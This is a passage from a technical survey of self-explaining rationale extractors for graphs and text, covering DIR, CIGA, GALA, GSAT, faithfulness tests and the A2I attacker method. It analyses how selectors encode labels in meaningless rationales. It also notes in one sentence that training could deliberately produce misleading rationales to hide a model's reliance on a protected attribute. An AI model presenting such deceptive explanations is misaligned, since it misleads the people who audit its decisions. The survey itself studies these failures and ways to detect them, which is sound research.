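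The objective does not reveal the mistake. With b = 0.9, a classifier that reads the base is right for 90% of these pairs, whichever motif DIR swaps in. If we ignore the remainder's multipliers, its risk is 0.39 for every swap, so the variance is zero and the base looks invariant. Only the motif's lower loss can move the selector off the base, and ordinary training provides the same incentive. Later work on graph rationales proved that swapping can even strengthen a shortcut.

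The theory does not resolve this problem. Wu and colleagues' first theorem takes the true C as given. Their second theorem states that only one model satisfies the objective, but its proof compares only models that receive the true C, not models that select different edges. Chen and colleagues object that the guarantee depends on the quality of the selector, which is itself vulnerable to spurious correlations.

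Miao and colleagues measured how often DIR's selector scores a randomly chosen motif edge above a randomly chosen base edge. It did so about 78% of the time at b = 0.5 and b = 0.7, but only 49% of the time at b = 0.9, which is no better than chance. In their runs at b = 0.9, the remainders probably contained many motif edges, so the swaps would have been poor interventions where the shortcut was strongest.

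## Later graph methods: can environments be manufactured, and are the rationales used?

DIR's swaps depend on a selector that has already separated the motif from the base. Later researchers replaced the swaps with comparisons between graphs that share a label, and worked out what the training data must contain for such methods to succeed. Others asked whether the predictor uses the subgraph presented as the rationale. If it also uses the rest of the graph, even a perfect rationale does not prevent it from relying on shortcuts.

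### Comparing graphs with the same label

The 2022 paper in which Chen and colleagues reran DIR also introduced CIGA (causality-inspired invariant graph learning). Its causal model has two hidden variables. C generates the true subgraph, such as a motif, and S generates the spurious subgraph, such as a base. The environment E influences S but not C. The label Y depends on C, and S can arise in two ways:

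- **Fully informative (C → S ← E):** once C is known, S says nothing more about the label. The palate sentence in the beer example behaves like this, and so do the bases in DIR's causal model.
- **Partially informative (Y → S ← E):** the label influences S, as it influenced the overall sentence in the beer example. The base then still helps to predict the label after the motif is known, so MMI rewards adding part of it.

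CIGA needs no environment labels. It relies on the idea that two graphs labeled "house" contain the same motif but often have different bases. It therefore looks for the rationale Z that solves

max I(Y; Z), where Z also maximizes I(Z; Z′ | Y),

under a limit on size. Z′ is the rationale of another training graph with the same label. To estimate the second quantity, CIGA turns each rationale into a vector h and minimizes a contrastive loss,

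−log [ e^φ(h, h′) / (e^φ(h, h′) + Σᵢ e^φ(h, hᵢ)) ]

where φ measures similarity, h′ comes from a graph with the same label, and each hᵢ comes from a graph with a different one. The loss is small when rationales from one class resemble each other more than they resemble the others.

The size of the true subgraph is usually unknown, so a second version of CIGA drops the size limit and adds a reward when the remainder predicts the label, as long as it does so no better than the rationale. If part of the base ends up in the rationale, the remainder loses that information and the score falls. CIGA thus tries to keep shortcuts out of the rationale, which is the opposite of the comprehensiveness that three-player extractors and MRD seek by trying to move everything predictive into it.

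Chen and colleagues prove that every solution to either objective yields a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case loss across environments. For the first objective, the proof also requires all true subgraphs to be the same size. Their framework assumes H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y), meaning that within a class the true part varies no more than the spurious part.

The CIGA experiments use Spurious-Motif graphs, where b is again the strength of the link between motif and base. ASAP is an extractor with no defense against shortcuts, and CNC uses a contrastive loss without a selector. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

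| Method | b = 0.33 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.49 | 55.48 | 49.64 |
| ASAP | 64.87 | 64.85 | 57.29 |
| CNC | 70.44 | 66.79 | 50.25 |
| CIGA, limited size | 71.07 | 63.23 | 51.78 |
| CIGA, second version | 77.33 | 69.29 | 63.41 |

The second version scores highest at every value of b, but its advantage over ordinary training is larger without a shortcut (17.8 points at b = 0.33) than with a strong one (13.8 at b = 0.9). As with DIR, much of the gain must come from something other than removing the shortcut, perhaps from better performance on the larger test graphs. The size-limited version does worse than ASAP at b = 0.6 and b = 0.9, although ASAP's results vary widely between runs.

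### Swapping with the wrong selector

A year later, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, analyzed swapping on a much simpler kind of graph. Each "two-piece graph" has a label of −1 or +1, with equal probability. It joins a true piece and a spurious piece, and each piece comes in one version per label. The true piece has the wrong version with probability α, and the spurious piece with probability β. Each environment is a pair (α, β), and only β varies across environments. In the environment (0.25, 0.1), the true piece matches the label 75% of the time and the spurious piece 90%.

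Suppose the training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2). Pooling them equally gives (0.25, 0.15). On the pooled data, the ideal loss is 0.562 for a predictor that reads the true piece and 0.423 for one that reads the shortcut. An MMI selector limited to one piece will therefore choose the shortcut and leave out the true piece.

DIR-style swapping then works as follows:

1. The supposed rationale of graph i is its spurious piece, which matches label Yᵢ with probability 0.85.
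2. The supposed remainder of graph j is its true piece, which depends on label Yⱼ.
3. The method joins the two and gives the new graph the label Yᵢ. Since Yᵢ and Yⱼ are unrelated, the true piece matches the new label only half the time.

The generated environment is (0.5, 0.15), so the true piece becomes random while the shortcut keeps its full strength. Training on equal numbers of original and generated graphs would reduce the true piece's match rate to 62.5% and leave the shortcut's at 85%. If the selector had chosen correctly, swapping would have produced (0.25, 0.5), making the shortcut random instead. Swapping therefore reinforces the selector's current choice, whether right or wrong.

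The real environment labels would help only if λ exceeded about 14. With them, InvRat's gap for the shortcut is 0.010, so λ would have to be that large for its selector to choose the true piece over the shortcut.

### What the training data must contain

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably find the true subgraph unless the data meet two conditions. The first, which they call variation sufficiency, is that for every spurious subgraph, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the true subgraph relates to the label in the same way in both. This condition fails when a shortcut is equally strong in every environment, and generating new graphs doesn't supply the missing variation.

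The second condition, variation consistency, concerns methods that have no environment labels. In the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), for example, the shortcut is stronger than the true piece in the first and weaker in the second. Pooling them gives (0.2, 0.2), and swapping the roles of the two pieces leaves the pooled data unchanged. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the same piece to be stronger in every environment. Their formula states only that H(C|Y) ≠ H(S|Y) in each environment, which this example satisfies, but their explanation makes clear that the order must also be consistent.

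They also write that this condition resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, which had shown that pooled data cannot identify the invariant feature. However, that counterexample meets both conditions. The shortcut is always the stronger feature in one of the counterexample's two worlds and always the weaker in the other, yet both worlds produce the same pooled data. The two conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient. A method must also assume something about which feature is stronger, or which one a network learns first.

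CIGA assumes that the true piece is more strongly correlated with the label than the spurious piece is. This assumption fails in the pooled environment (0.25, 0.15), where two graphs with the same label share the same version of the true piece 62.5% of the time and of the spurious piece 74.5% of the time. CIGA's contrastive objective therefore favors the spurious piece.

### An assistant that learns the shortcut

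GALA (graph invariant learning assistant), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, changes which graphs CIGA compares. It has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network, the assistant, on the pooled graphs.
2. Find pairs of graphs that have the same label but received different predictions from the assistant, and make their rationales more similar.
3. Find pairs that have different labels but received the same prediction, and make their rationales less similar.

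In the example, the assistant model predicts labels from the shortcut and is right for 85% of the graphs. Two graphs with the same label never share a spurious piece if the model is right about only one of them. They still share the true piece 62.5% of the time, so the comparison now favors the true piece.

The reasoning reverses when the true piece is stronger than the shortcut. If the true piece matches the label 85% of the time and the shortcut 75%, the most probable label always agrees with the true piece, even for an assistant that uses both. Pairs with different predictions then never share the true piece, so the comparison favors the shortcut. Chen and colleagues argue that the true piece is still the solution here, but their theorem assumes that, for a given label, the spurious subgraphs in the two groups share no information, which requires a suitable split to begin with.

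The tests of GALA used two-piece graphs with three classes. In the table, "80 / 60" means the true piece has a strength of 80% and the shortcut 60%. The second row is an extractor trained with an ordinary loss, so comparing it with the first row isolates the effect of selecting. GREA refines DIR's swapping.

| Method | 80 / 60 | 80 / 70 | 80 / 90 | 70 / 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, whole graph | 77.33 | 75.65 | 51.37 | 42.73 |
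| Selector with ordinary loss | 83.84 | 83.05 | 53.37 | 38.28 |
| GREA | 82.86 | 82.72 | 50.34 | 39.01 |
| CIGA | 84.03 | 83.21 | 57.87 | 43.62 |
| GALA | 84.27 | 83.65 | 76.42 | 72.50 |

Selection alone raises accuracy by about 7 points when the true piece is stronger than the shortcut. When the shortcut is much stronger, selection lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, not much more than the variation between runs. Adding swapping to selection helps only in the last column, by 0.7 points. GIL and MoleOOD, which infer environments, do no better. GIL scores about the same as selection alone, and MoleOOD scores below ordinary training in every column.

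GALA is the only method in the table that does well with both strong and weak shortcuts. Its success with a strong shortcut fits the theory, and removing its contrastive penalty made the 70 / 90 result much worse. Its success with a weak shortcut is harder to explain. GALA also uses the ordinary prediction loss, which favors the stronger piece, and this may outweigh a comparison that favors the weaker one.

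GALA reached 68.94% on graphs made from handwritten digits, where color was the shortcut, compared with 21.56% for ordinary training and 15.83% for CIGA. The dataset is a good match for GALA's assumption because color is easy to learn and predicts the training labels well.

### Soft edge weights

For a fair comparison, Chen and colleagues built all the extractors on the architecture of GSAT, the method of Miao and colleagues that adds noise to edges. For each edge, GSAT joins the vectors of the two end nodes and computes a probability of keeping the edge. As *i-WiViG* (2025) describes, this probability then serves as the edge's weight in the forward pass. GSAT therefore doesn't remove edges, and an edge with a weight of 0.3 still passes on 30% of its message.

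Miao and colleagues chose this design because rationales vary in size. The groups of atoms that make a molecule insoluble, for example, range from a single chlorine atom to a large group with ten carbon atoms. A limit on the number of edges would suit one but not the other, so they limit information instead. For an edge with probability p, the penalty is

p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r))

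where r is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero at p = r, so an edge that doesn't help prediction moves towards r, and not towards zero. With r = 0.7, keeping an edge for certain costs 0.36 and removing it for certain costs 1.20.

The weight left on the other edges can be substantial. An average Spurious-Motif training graph has about 35 edges, six of which form the house. If the selector gives the motif edges a weight of 1 and leaves the others at 0.7, the base has a total weight of 20.3 and the motif only 6. A picture of the six strongest edges would show a perfect rationale, even though most of the weight in the predictor's input would come from the base. Unlike a binary mask, these weights don't guarantee that edges outside the rationale are excluded from the predictor's input.

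Soft weights also change what the predictor computes. In *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) define the subgraph multilinear extension as the average prediction over all the subgraphs a selector might draw, weighted by probability. Running the predictor once with the edge probabilities as weights only approximates this average. Suppose a predictor outputs max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 if edges a and b are both present and 0 otherwise. When each edge has a probability of 0.5, the average output is 0.25, but a single pass with both weights at 0.5 gives 0. Chen and colleagues argue that finding the right subgraph requires an accurate approximation, and that existing extractors do not provide one.

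Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) show in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* that even giving an edge a weight of zero can differ from removing it. Suppose a node averages the messages from three neighbors. Deleting two of the edges makes the third message count in full. Setting two messages to zero but keeping their edges makes the third count for only one third, because the average still divides by three. The two operations are equivalent in networks that add messages, but in networks that adjust for the number of neighbors or use attention, the choice affected which edges looked important. The researchers built one edge ranking with each operation, and in nine of eleven cases each ranking scored better when tested with the operation used to build it.

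### How much the rest of the graph leaks through

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, were early to test whether graph extractors are as faithful as claimed, and found limitations in both the models and the faithfulness measures. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, report that in the 2023 work the predictor seemed more faithful to random subgraphs than to its own explanations.

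Azzolin and colleagues identify four ways to keep unselected structure out of the prediction:

- **Hard scores:** unselected edges get a weight of exactly zero.
- **Explanation readout:** the final summary of the graph covers only the selected part, instead of averaging over every node.
- **Content features:** the predictor reads the original node features. The selector's internal vectors already mix in information from neighboring nodes, selected or not.
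- **Local aggregation:** nodes receive messages only from their neighbors. Some networks add a virtual node connected to all the others, which carries information across the whole graph.

GSAT uses the original features, but its scores are soft and it reads out over the whole graph. CIGA keeps only the highest-scoring edges and restricts the readout, but some versions pass the selector's internal vectors to the predictor.

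To measure faithfulness, they altered the rest of the graph, which should leave the output unchanged (sufficiency), and then altered the rationale, which should change it (necessity). The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of the two, scaled so that higher is better. The table shows the results of forcing the scores of two extractors to be hard. Each cell gives accuracy, then faithfulness. RAGE is another extractor with soft edge weights.

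| Dataset | GSAT | GSAT, hard scores | RAGE | RAGE, hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaMS (synthetic shapes) | 100 / 35 | 98 / 21 | 96 / 33 | 97 / 46 |
| Motif2 (motifs on bases) | 92 / 61 | 53 / 24 | 83 / 64 | 85 / 65 |
| Motif-Size (motifs on bases) | 90 / 60 | 54 / 22 | 74 / 63 | 78 / 65 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 79 / 27 | 71 / 31 | 82 / 33 | 84 / 46 |

RAGE improved on every dataset, but GSAT lost almost 40 points of accuracy on two of them. GSAT's training accuracy dropped too, so the likely cause is difficulty in training with exact zeros. The result does not prove that GSAT had relied on the base. Restricting the readout was safer. Excluding two datasets where sparse rationales seemed to offer no benefit, this restriction raised faithfulness in 10 of 15 cases and left it unchanged in four.

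Faithfulness also matters for robustness. Azzolin and colleagues prove that if changing the rest of the graph can change the output, the prediction isn't invariant, even if the selector finds exactly the true subgraph. They also prove an upper bound on how much the average probability given to the correct label can differ between training-like and OOD data. The bound grows as the rationale deviates from the true subgraph or becomes less sufficient. In their experiments with GSAT, CIGA and the adversarially trained extractor LECI, a combined score for plausibility and faithfulness had a correlation of −0.83 with this difference. But the correlation rests on very few points, and a small difference does not mean good predictions, because a model that gives the same probabilities for every input would also show almost no difference.

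Fixing the leaks sometimes greatly improved OOD accuracy. Restricting the readout raised LECI's accuracy on the colored digits from 26% to 58%, and adding hard scores and local aggregation raised it to 75%.

### Rationales that only encode the answer

Preventing leaks in the predictor does not ensure that the rationale shows the real basis of the decision, because the selector reads the whole graph. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a graph's label is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node for positive graphs and the green node for negative ones. The predictor learns to read violet as positive and green as negative. It is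 perfectly accurate and uses only the rationale, but the rationale omits the red and blue nodes that determined the selector's choice.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that this kind of solution is optimal for five extractors, including GSAT, if every graph contains a set of such recurring nodes, one for each class, and the selector's scores are hard. The penalties that keep rationales short contribute to the problem, because a faithful rationale showing all the red and blue nodes would incur a large penalty, while a single green node incurs the smallest possible one. DIR falls outside the theorem because it keeps a fixed share of the graph, but it still reached 98.0% accuracy on the colored nodes when the researchers set that share to 1%.

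The first experiment deliberately produced rationales made of irrelevant parts of the input, by adding a training loss that rewards selecting them. On handwritten digits, DIR trained this way reached 94.7% accuracy while displaying background pixels. Without the added loss, it reached only 41.8%, so signalling the answer through the choice of pixels can even make training easier. Someone who controls the training could use this method to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute.

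They then trained the extractors normally, with settings that favored small rationales. To detect bad rationales, they used a new test that keeps the rationale in place, removes various other parts of the graph, and checks whether the prediction changes. The table gives accuracy and the share of rationales that failed the test, both in percent.

| Extractor and data | Accuracy | Failed the test | Typical rationale |
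|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, red and blue nodes | 98.9 | 86.8 | green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8 | 99.5 | background |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7 | 2.4 | the digit |
| DIR, film reviews | 82.5 | 49.5 | punctuation and common words |
| SMGNN, film reviews | 83.0 | 4.3 | emotional words |
| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |

Accuracy doesn't measure whether rationales are meaningful, and the same extractor can give good rationales on one dataset and useless ones on another. The test can reject a good rationale if the reduced graph is too unusual for the model. It also can't detect irrelevant material in a rationale that contains the real reason, so it accepts GSAT's whole-sentence rationales. With 50 altered graphs per example, it caught only about half of the bad rationales from the deliberately misleading models for red and blue nodes. Older measures often did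 worse. A common one deletes everything outside the rationale, runs the model again, and checks whether the prediction changes. If only the green node remains, there are no more blue nodes than red ones, so the selector picks green again and the prediction stays the same.

Weak limits on size cause a different problem by leaving room for unnecessary edges in a rationale. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025) traces disagreement between models trained from different random starting points to this extra room, and finds that combining the explanations of several models helps. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, examine disagreement within one model. When an extractor processes its own rationale, it may select different edges, because each edge's score depends on the weights of the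 edges around it. Their correction lowers the scores of edges that change on the second pass and adds 4% to 6% more computation. In their tests, the changes mostly affected edges outside the true motif. When they tightened the size penalty on SMGNN instead, accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%, and the scores of the motif edges became unstable too. Stability doesn't prove that a rationale is meaningful, since the green node would also be selected again.

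Explanations of whole classes can fail in a similar way. ProtGNN and PGIB learn typical subgraphs, called prototypes, for each class. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) masked the highest-weighted prototypes and found that the predictions hardly changed.

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra et al., 2025) shows that, under ideal conditions, common extractors look for the smallest subgraph that receives the same prediction as the whole graph. This works well if the label depends on whether a motif is present, because adding more of the graph cannot remove the motif. It works badly if the label depends on the whole graph, as with counts of red and blue nodes or the rule "no node is isolated". A single edge satisfies the rule about isolated nodes, but it also satisfies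 the rule "there is at least one edge", so a reader cannot tell from the rationale which rule the model follows.

### Real molecules under a change of data

Molecules seem well suited to selection, because a small group of atoms often determines a chemical property. DrugOOD, a benchmark for predicting how strongly drug candidates act on their targets, tests this with training and test molecules that differ in laboratory test (assay), core structure (scaffold), or size. Chen and colleagues (2022) compared three earlier extractors, including DIR, with ordinary training on one version of each split, and all three did worse on every split. CIGA's second version did better than ordinary training on every split, but by only 0.9 to 1.4 points.

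The GALA paper repeated the comparison on six splits, using two measures of drug activity (EC50 and Ki). The table gives the area under the curve, where random guessing scores 50.

| Split | Ordinary training | Selector, ordinary loss | GREA | GSAT | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EC50, assay | 76.42 | 72.99 | 66.87 | 76.07 | 75.03 | 77.56 |
| EC50, scaffold | 64.56 | 63.62 | 63.14 | 63.58 | 65.41 | 66.28 |
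| EC50, size | 61.61 | 62.55 | 59.20 | 61.12 | 64.10 | 64.25 |
| Ki, assay | 74.61 | 72.40 | 73.17 | 72.26 | 73.95 | 77.92 |
| Ki, scaffold | 69.38 | 72.01 | 67.82 | 70.16 | 71.87 | 73.17 |
| Ki, size | 76.63 | 73.15 | 73.52 | 75.78 | 74.46 | 77.40 |

Compared with ordinary training, selecting with an ordinary loss helps on two splits and hurts on four, with an average drop of 1.1 points. Swapping is worse on all six, by 3.2 points on average. GALA is better on all six, by 2.2 points on average, although on EC50 assay and Ki size the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

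These gains are small compared with the performance lost when the data shifts. On the same six datasets, the reference model for unshifted data averages 87.4, ordinary training 70.5, and GALA 72.8. GALA therefore recovers 2.3 of the 16.9 points lost.

It is also unclear how much of GALA's gain depends on its selector, because no model in the comparison applies GALA's pairing to whole graphs. In the 2022 tests, CIGA's limited-size version beat CNC, which chooses its pairs carefully as GALA does but has no selector, by 0.3 points for assay, 1.8 for scaffold and 1.5 for size. A selector may therefore add something when the training objective also discourages shortcuts.

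In their 2025 study of faithfulness, Azzolin and colleagues found that the extractors had almost no advantage on LBAPcore, another collection of real molecules. An ordinary graph network with no defense against OOD data scored 69.7, compared with 71 for LECI, 70 for GSAT and 69 for CIGA. The extractors tended to give all the edges in a molecule similar scores, so they were hardly selecting. When the researchers used the three changes that had helped so much on the colored digits to make LECI depend more strictly on its rationale, its score fell from 71 to 59 and its faithfulness from 43 to 21. On these molecules, a sparse subgraph may leave out information needed for the prediction.

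## When the selector creates the correlation in clean data

If a selector picks a violet node from positive graphs and a green node from negative ones, node color predicts the label among the selected nodes, even though the two are unrelated in the original data. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues argue that a selector can do the same in text, making a meaningless token predictive by choosing when to select it, so cleaning the data does not remove every spurious correlation. Their remedy, A2I (attack to inspection and instruction), trains a second selector to find such tokens.

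### A count with full stops

Suppose a dataset has 100 favorable and 100 unfavorable reviews, and every review contains both full stops and commas. The selector picks a full stop from each favorable review and a comma from each unfavorable one.

| | Favorable | Unfavorable | Share favorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that contain a full stop | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Rationales that consist of a full stop | 100 | 0 | 100% |

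In the data, a full stop gives no information about the label. But the predictor receives only the rationales, so it learns that a full stop means a favorable review. In symbols, Y ⊥ Z does not imply Y ⊥ Z | g, where g is the selector. MMI is meant to use the data distribution P(Y, Z), but training estimates P(Y, Z | g).

Such a code can grow from a chance imbalance. Suppose an untrained selector picks a full stop from 55 favorable and 45 unfavorable reviews, and a comma from the rest. The predictor learns to give "favorable" a probability of 0.55 after a full stop and 0.45 after a comma. For a favorable review, the loss is then 0.60 with a full stop and 0.80 with a comma. The next update therefore makes the selector more likely to pick a full stop from favorable reviews, which makes the predictor more confident.

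The code works only if the selector first predicts the label from the whole review and then encodes it in which words it selects, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned.

### Earlier examples

Researchers had seen such codes before and called the problem degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) found signs of such a code when it trained Lei and colleagues' extractor to predict the appearance scores of beers. Most appearance reviews begin with the beer's color, so a selector can select some color words for good scores and others for bad ones. The extractor reached 76.4% accuracy on development data, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) describes a selector that received a label predicted from the full text and learned to include a full stop for positive examples and a comma for negative ones.

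In the clearest case, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained an extractor called L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. It classified the digits with 96.0% accuracy, which would be impossible from one pixel unless the pixel's position encoded the label. They also prove that the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor selects at most one feature under three conditions: the input fully determines the label, it has at least as many features as there are classes, and the training objective includes a penalty that grows with the number of selected features. A selector can therefore encode the label because doing so is optimal under the training objective, as well as by accident.

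Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper on MCD had already covered these correlations under the name "mask correlation", although the 2025 paper presents them as a new type. The 2025 paper's new contribution is the method for finding and suppressing them.

### The test with arbitrary selections

To show the effect, Liu and colleagues used the decorrelated beer reviews and the aroma score. They trained a selector only to satisfy the limits on length and fragmentation, so it picked an arbitrary 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. The full-review predictor was only about 58% accurate on the same selections. They concluded that the selections contained little real evidence and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns.

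Memorization is a more likely explanation for the 95%. A code like the one with full stops should also work on new reviews, because the selector treats them the same way as training reviews, but the first predictor did much worse on validation reviews. This selector also never received a training signal from the labels, so nothing trained it to develop a code. The training set has about 30,000 reviews, and a tenth of a review is about 14 words, which are often sufficient to identify the review. Liu and colleagues mention overfitting but attribute it to the meaningless patterns.

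The 58% is also hard to interpret. The full-text predictor had never trained on fragments, and Jethani and colleagues warn that a model's output on such unfamiliar inputs can be misleading. They propose a better check, EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on masks that keep each feature with probability one half, whatever the input contains. These masks cannot encode the label, so an ideal evaluator learns how much any subset of features reveals about it. If a rationale works with its own predictor but not with the evaluator, the selector's choice of features probably encodes the label. Liu and colleagues do not report this check.

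### An attacker that searches for the code

A2I adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for text on which the predictor gives the wrong answer. Write g(X) for the selector's rationale, a(X) for the attacker's, f for the predictor and H for the cross-entropy between a target and a prediction. With two classes, training alternates between two losses:

attacker: H(1 − Y, f(a(X)))
selector and predictor: H(Y, f(g(X))) + H([½, ½], f(a(X)))

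The first loss trains only the attacker. The second trains the selector and predictor together on the usual first term, and only the predictor on the added term. With n classes, the attacker's target is a randomly chosen wrong class, and the predictor is trained to assign each class a probability of 1/n on the attacker's text.

In the example with full stops, one round works as follows:

1. The predictor has learned that a full stop means "favorable".
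2. The attacker receives an unfavorable review and selects a full stop from it, so the predictor answers "favorable".
3. The predictor learns to give both labels a probability of one half on the attacker's text.
4. Full stops now predict the label less well, so the selector can lower its loss by choosing text that the attacker can't find in reviews of the opposite class.

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used a similar idea earlier. It trains one selector to find evidence of a class in texts that belong to it, and another to find evidence of the same class in texts that do not. A third network is trained to tell their selections apart. Because punctuation occurs in both kinds of text, the second selector can copy any punctuation code, so using one gives the first selector no advantage. A2I needs only one extra selector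 and can be added to existing extractors.

### Does real evidence survive?

A negative review may contain real praise, and the attacker can select it. The predictor then has to treat this praise as neutral when it should classify it as positive. Liu and colleagues argue that the predictor will still lean toward the positive class, assuming that positive evidence is at least as common in positive texts as in negative ones.

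Let P₁ be the share of positive texts that contain a piece of positive evidence, and P₂ the share of negative texts that contain it. Suppose the selector picks it in the first group and the attacker picks it in the second. If c is the probability of "positive" that the predictor gives to this evidence, its loss is proportional to

−P₁ ln c − ½P₂ [ln c + ln(1 − c)]

which is smallest at

c = 1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

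If P₂ is no larger than P₁, c is at least 0.75. The table shows the result for evidence that occurs in every positive text.

| Negative texts that contain it | Predictor's confidence in "positive" | Selector's loss on positive texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.29 |

However, the last row also describes the full stop, which occurs in every review. The assumption therefore does not distinguish real evidence from a code, and the guarantee of 0.75 applies to both. As the last column shows, text that is rare in the opposite class gives the selector a lower loss, which favors real evidence. A2I penalizes codes but does not rule them out, and it has less effect when real evidence is also common in both classes.

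The attack success rates are more reassuring. An attack succeeds when the predictor gives the wrong label to the attacker's text. Against the plain extractor, attacks succeeded very often on all three beer aspects. After training with A2I, the rate was around 50%, about what random answers would give. If a full-stop code had remained with a confidence of 0.75, a well-trained attacker would still have succeeded almost every time.

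But the high rate against the plain extractor does not prove that the extractor used codes. The attacker could also select a genuine complaint about the taste from a review that praises the beer's appearance. Liu and colleagues consider this useful, because training the predictor to treat the complaint as neutral teaches it which aspect matters. In that case, part of A2I's benefit comes from reducing confusion between aspects, which is a separate problem from correlations created by the selector.

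### Results on reviews and graphs

Liu and colleagues added A2I to the plain extractor and to the folded extractor. The folded extractor is the stronger baseline because *FR* (2022) designed its shared encoder to stop the predictor from reliably classifying uninformative rationales. The table gives F1 against the gold rationales. The beer rows use the decorrelated reviews, with rationales covering about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text.

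| Data | Plain | Plain + A2I | Folded | Folded + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 48.8 / 72.1 / 65.7 | 57.8 / 76.2 / 73.3 | 50.8 / 80.2 / 72.3 | 57.7 / 82.7 / 74.6 |
| Beer aroma | 63.7 / 49.8 / 52.0 | 66.6 / 54.5 / 57.0 | 64.2 / 69.4 / 53.2 | 66.9 / 71.2 / 55.1 |
| Beer palate | 58.7 / 58.8 / 41.5 | 62.0 / 59.7 / 43.7 | 60.2 / 51.7 / 40.1 | 62.6 / 53.7 / 44.2 |
| Hotel location | 47.1 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 57.3 |
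| Hotel service | 33.5 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 31.6 | 36.4 | 38.7 | 39.4 |
| BA2Motifs (graphs) | 36.4 | 40.0 | 39.6 | 42.3 |
| GOODMotif (graphs) | 43.2 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 46.1 |

A2I raised F1 in every comparison. On beer reviews, the average gain was 4.4 points for the plain extractor and 3.0 for the folded one. With BERT, the folded extractor's F1 rose from 26.4 to 33.6 for appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 for aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 for palate.

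All the text results come from a single random seed. Liu and colleagues argue that twelve settings under one seed are enough to rule out luck. The consistency makes it unlikely that A2I has no effect, but the size of any one gain is uncertain. For example, the plain extractor scored 49.8 for aroma at 20%, and A2I raised this to 54.5. *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 64.9 for the plain extractor on the decorrelated aroma reviews when it selects 16% of the text, so the baseline at 20% may have been an unusually poor run. The hotel scores for the two baselines also come from the *FR* paper instead of new runs.

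The graph results are averages over five seeds, and none of the four gains exceeds the baseline's standard deviation. On BA2Motifs, the plain extractor's accuracy was 95.2% both with and without A2I, although its F1 was 40 or lower.

It's also unclear how common codes were in the plain extractor. Liu and colleagues give the example of a favorable review whose rationale is a single full stop, but they describe it as cherry-picked. When the plain extractor selected 10% of the text, 69% to 81% of the words it selected were in the gold sentences. Since none of the tests uses data with different correlations from the training data, the gains in F1 are evidence that the rationales are more plausible, but not that they are more robust.

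Zhao and colleagues provoked the failure by first training the predictor alone until it overfitted to uninformative text. After 20 epochs of this training on palate, the plain extractor had an F1 of 0.6 and an accuracy of 75.6%. That accuracy is not evidence of correct prediction from a meaningless rationale, because 77% of the development reviews and 98% of the annotated ones are positive, so always answering "positive" would do at least as well. The folded extractor had an F1 of 52.9, and Zhao and colleagues' own method, which trains the selector and the predictor in turn while keeping the other fixed, had 67.1. The experiment would be a good test for A2I, which they did not include.

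### Comparison with a language model

Liu and colleagues also asked llama-3.1-8b-instruct, a small language model, to extract rationales. They either gave it two worked examples or fine-tuned it on the labels alone. The table compares its F1 with that of the folded extractor using A2I, which selected about 10% of the text.

| Data | Llama, two examples | Llama, fine-tuned | Folded + A2I |
|---|---|---|---|
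| Beer appearance | 15.7 | 60.2 | 57.7 |
| Beer aroma | 20.6 | 59.8 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 16.4 | 50.4 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 51.6 | 46.8 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 48.3 | 53.3 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 41.1 | 39.9 | 39.4 |

The much smaller extractor is competitive with Llama, but it had a target rationale length and Llama did not. About half of Llama's answers on some hotel data gave no clear label, so Liu and colleagues don't report its accuracy.

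The language model's scores also depend heavily on how researchers use it. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same three hotel aspects and got F1 scores of 42.8, 36.0 and 23.6 with examples in the prompt, and 34.0, 35.4 and 25.0 after fine-tuning. Their fine-tuned score for service is almost 18 points below the one Liu and colleagues got. The model dates from 2024, so neither comparison shows how well current language models would do.

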